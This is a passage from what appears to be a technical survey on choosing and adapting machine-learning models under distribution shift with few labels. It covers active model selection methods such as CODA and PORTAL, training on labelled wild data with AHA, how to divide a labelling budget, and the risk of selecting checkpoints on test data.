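In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of targeting on PACS. They compared a standard prediction method with an alternative that helped on some batches of images and hurt on others. Using the alternative on every batch lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. They then labelled three images per batch and used the alternative only if it made fewer mistakes on those three. Accuracy on the remaining images rose by 0.94 points when the three were chosen at random and by 1.79 points when they were the ones on which the two methods' predictions differed most.

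### Active model selection

With dozens of candidates, labeling one image may help compare some pairs of models but not others. Active model selection means choosing which inputs to label to find the best candidate with as few labels as possible. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, 2012) studied a version in which each test evaluates one model on one random example, and showed that finding the best testing plan is computationally hard in general. Newer methods use each label to test every candidate at once.

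Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, first give every candidate the same probability of being the best. They label the example they expect to reduce the uncertainty most, then multiply the probability of each candidate that got it right by (1 − ε)/ε, relative to those that got it wrong. This factor is 1.5 when ε = 0.4, but 9 when ε = 0.1, so a few lucky answers can then decide the outcome. They set ε without labels, by treating the candidates' most common answer as correct and finding the value that works best.

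Across 18 collections of models, this cut the labels needed to find the best model by up to 94% compared with the strongest alternative. In three collections, however, it needed more labels than the strongest alternative to get reliably within one point of the best model. The largest excess was 24%, on a dataset with a severe shift.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* introduces a method called CODA, which also learns which classes each candidate confuses. It works in four steps:

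1. Add up all the candidates' predictions to get a provisional label for each image, and use these to make a first estimate of each candidate's errors by class.
2. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the best.
3. Ask a person to label the image that should reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate most.
4. Update the error estimates and return to step 2.

On 26 tasks with over 3,500 models in total, CODA found a model within one point of the best more than half the time with fewer than 25 labels, and over 80% of the time with fewer than 100. Some of this success came from the first step, since the provisional labels alone led to a choice within a point of the best on about 11 of the tasks.

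The published results also allow a comparison with ID validation. These are regrets in percentage points:

| Task | ID validation | CODA, no labels | 100 random labels | CODA, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new cameras | 9.8 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 4.3 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Satellite images | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| DomainNet, average of 12 shifts | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

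On the first two tasks, even 100 random labels removed most of the regret. On the satellite images, selecting with 100 labels did worse than ID validation, because 100 labels are too few to rank 240 similar checkpoints. The figures for labelled selection are averages over only five runs, so differences of half a point mean little. The WILDS tasks overstate the usual benefit of labels, because the researchers left out two WILDS datasets on which ID validation had a regret of only 0.1 points.

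CODA can fail badly. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its regret rose from 0.4 points after 50 labels to 56 points after 100, compared with 2.9 points when 100 examples were labelled at random. It had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same answer, because it wrongly estimated that the two classes were about equally common. A practitioner could guard against this by also labelling a small random sample and checking the chosen model on it.

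*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) extends active selection to models that generate text, where answers are harder to compare than class labels.

PORTAL, the method that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose, also stops labelling once no other candidate could overtake the leader with the remaining labels, or once the possible gain is worth less than another label. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it used 612 labels and reached 79.26% accuracy, while a rule that always labelled the images with the largest differences used 7,065 and reached 79.20%. In these tests, the labels mainly protected against a bad default. One of the candidates, used throughout without labels, scored 79.65% on the CIFAR-10 images. On PACS, when images arrived sorted by class, the same type of candidate scored only 22.58%, while PORTAL scored 51.28%.

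More labels help only if they represent the data the model will be used on. Suppose A is 2 points better than B on that data, but the labelled images all come from one camera, on which B is 1 point better. If the difference between A and B on a single image has a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of choosing B is 63% with 100 labels and almost 100% with 10,000, according to the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for such biased samples.

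### Training on the labels

Labels from the wild data can also improve the model. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) starts with a detector's unusualness scores for the wild images. Sunny cars mostly score low and deer mostly score high, while snowy cars overlap with both. AHA uses half its labels to search for the score at which known and unknown classes are equally common. It uses the other half on images just above and below that score, where the detector is least able to separate the two. The labelled snowy cars then help train the classifier, and the labelled deer help train the detector.

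If the highest-scoring images were labelled instead, most would be deer. In a test with 500 labels, that approach found 413 images of unknown classes and 87 noisy images of known classes. AHA found 264 images of unknown classes, 219 noisy images of known classes and 17 clean images. AHA's OOD accuracy was 88.80%, compared with 85.44% for labelling the highest-scoring images, and its FPR95 was 4.69%, compared with 8.47%.

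With 1,000 labels, AHA averaged 90.00% OOD accuracy and 3.54% FPR95 over five sets of unknowns. SCONE, which uses the same wild data without labels, averaged 84.95% and 19.33%.

*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* chooses images by a gradient score like SAL's and labels those with the highest scores. With textures as the unknown class, the results were:

| Labels | OOD accuracy | FPR95 |
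|---|---|---|
| None (SCONE) | 85.56% | 37.15% |
| 100 | 86.62% | 22.16% |
| 500 | 89.96% | 7.50% |
| 1,000 | 90.31% | 4.91% |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 89.22% | 9.45% |
| 2,000 | 91.09% | 3.60% |

Labeling randomly chosen examples produced about three quarters of the gain in OOD accuracy and most of the gain in detection. Having labels therefore mattered more than carefully choosing which examples to label, at least at this budget.

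### Dividing a small budget

These gains support the objection that labels good enough to choose a model are also good enough to train one, and so should not be spent on selection at all. Whether training is the better use depends on how much the candidates differ. For two candidates half a point apart, selecting with 570 labels on examples where they disagree gains half a point, while training with 500 labels gained 4.4 points in the table above. For SCONE's margins of −2 and −10, selecting with about 100 labels gains 26 points. Training with 1,000 labels on the same mixture then adds only about 4 more points, although it also cuts FPR95 from about 11% to 0.1%.

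Before labelling any images, a practitioner can check how often the candidates disagree on the unlabelled data. The accuracies of two candidates can't differ by more than the share of known-class images on which they disagree. If all the candidates give nearly the same answers, choosing between them can barely change accuracy, and the labels are better used for training.

Some labels can serve for both selection and training if selection comes first, because a model's accuracy on images it has trained on is not a fair test. PORTAL uses each new label to compare the existing candidates, then to train a new candidate for later batches. On PACS, adding these trained candidates raised accuracy from 59.68% to 72.64%.

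Measuring how well the final model works also takes labels that were not used in training or selection. They must come from a random sample, since images on which the models disagree are harder than average. With 200 labelled shifted images, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points. Holding back labels for this hurts the model only slightly. In the table above, training on 500 labels instead of 1,000 lowered OOD accuracy by 0.35 points and raised FPR95 by 2.6 points. Detection performance is harder to estimate precisely. If a tenth of the wild images show new classes, a random sample of 500 contains about 50 of them, and an FPR95 of 7.5% then has a standard error of 3.7 points.

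Reporting scores on the same images used to select a checkpoint can be badly misleading under a shift. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) examines methods that brighten dark photographs, scored in decibels by how closely the output matches a reference. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images raised the score by 0.08 to 0.16 decibels on a benchmark where validation and test scores moved together. On a benchmark whose test references were darker than its training references, it raised the score by 0.92 and 2.03 decibels in two runs, by selecting an early checkpoint that still made pictures too dark.

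A small labelled set also becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 64 candidates all have a true accuracy of 85% and make unrelated mistakes. On 50 labelled images, the highest-scoring one will typically get 47 or 48 right and appear to be about 95% accurate. The figure of 49 images for the easy choice assumed just two candidates, and the same number gives less protection against a wrong choice when there are many.

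*AutoAdapt* (2026) reports this problem with medical records. Choosing the top-scoring setup from a few labelled patients often meant switching because of an unstable ranking, and could do worse than keeping one fixed setup. Its selector therefore rejects a change unless the results for individual patients support it strongly enough. A team needs the same caution if it reuses 50 images every month to choose a margin, a stopping point and then a new architecture. Each choice fits the system a little more closely to those images, so later rounds need fresh labels.
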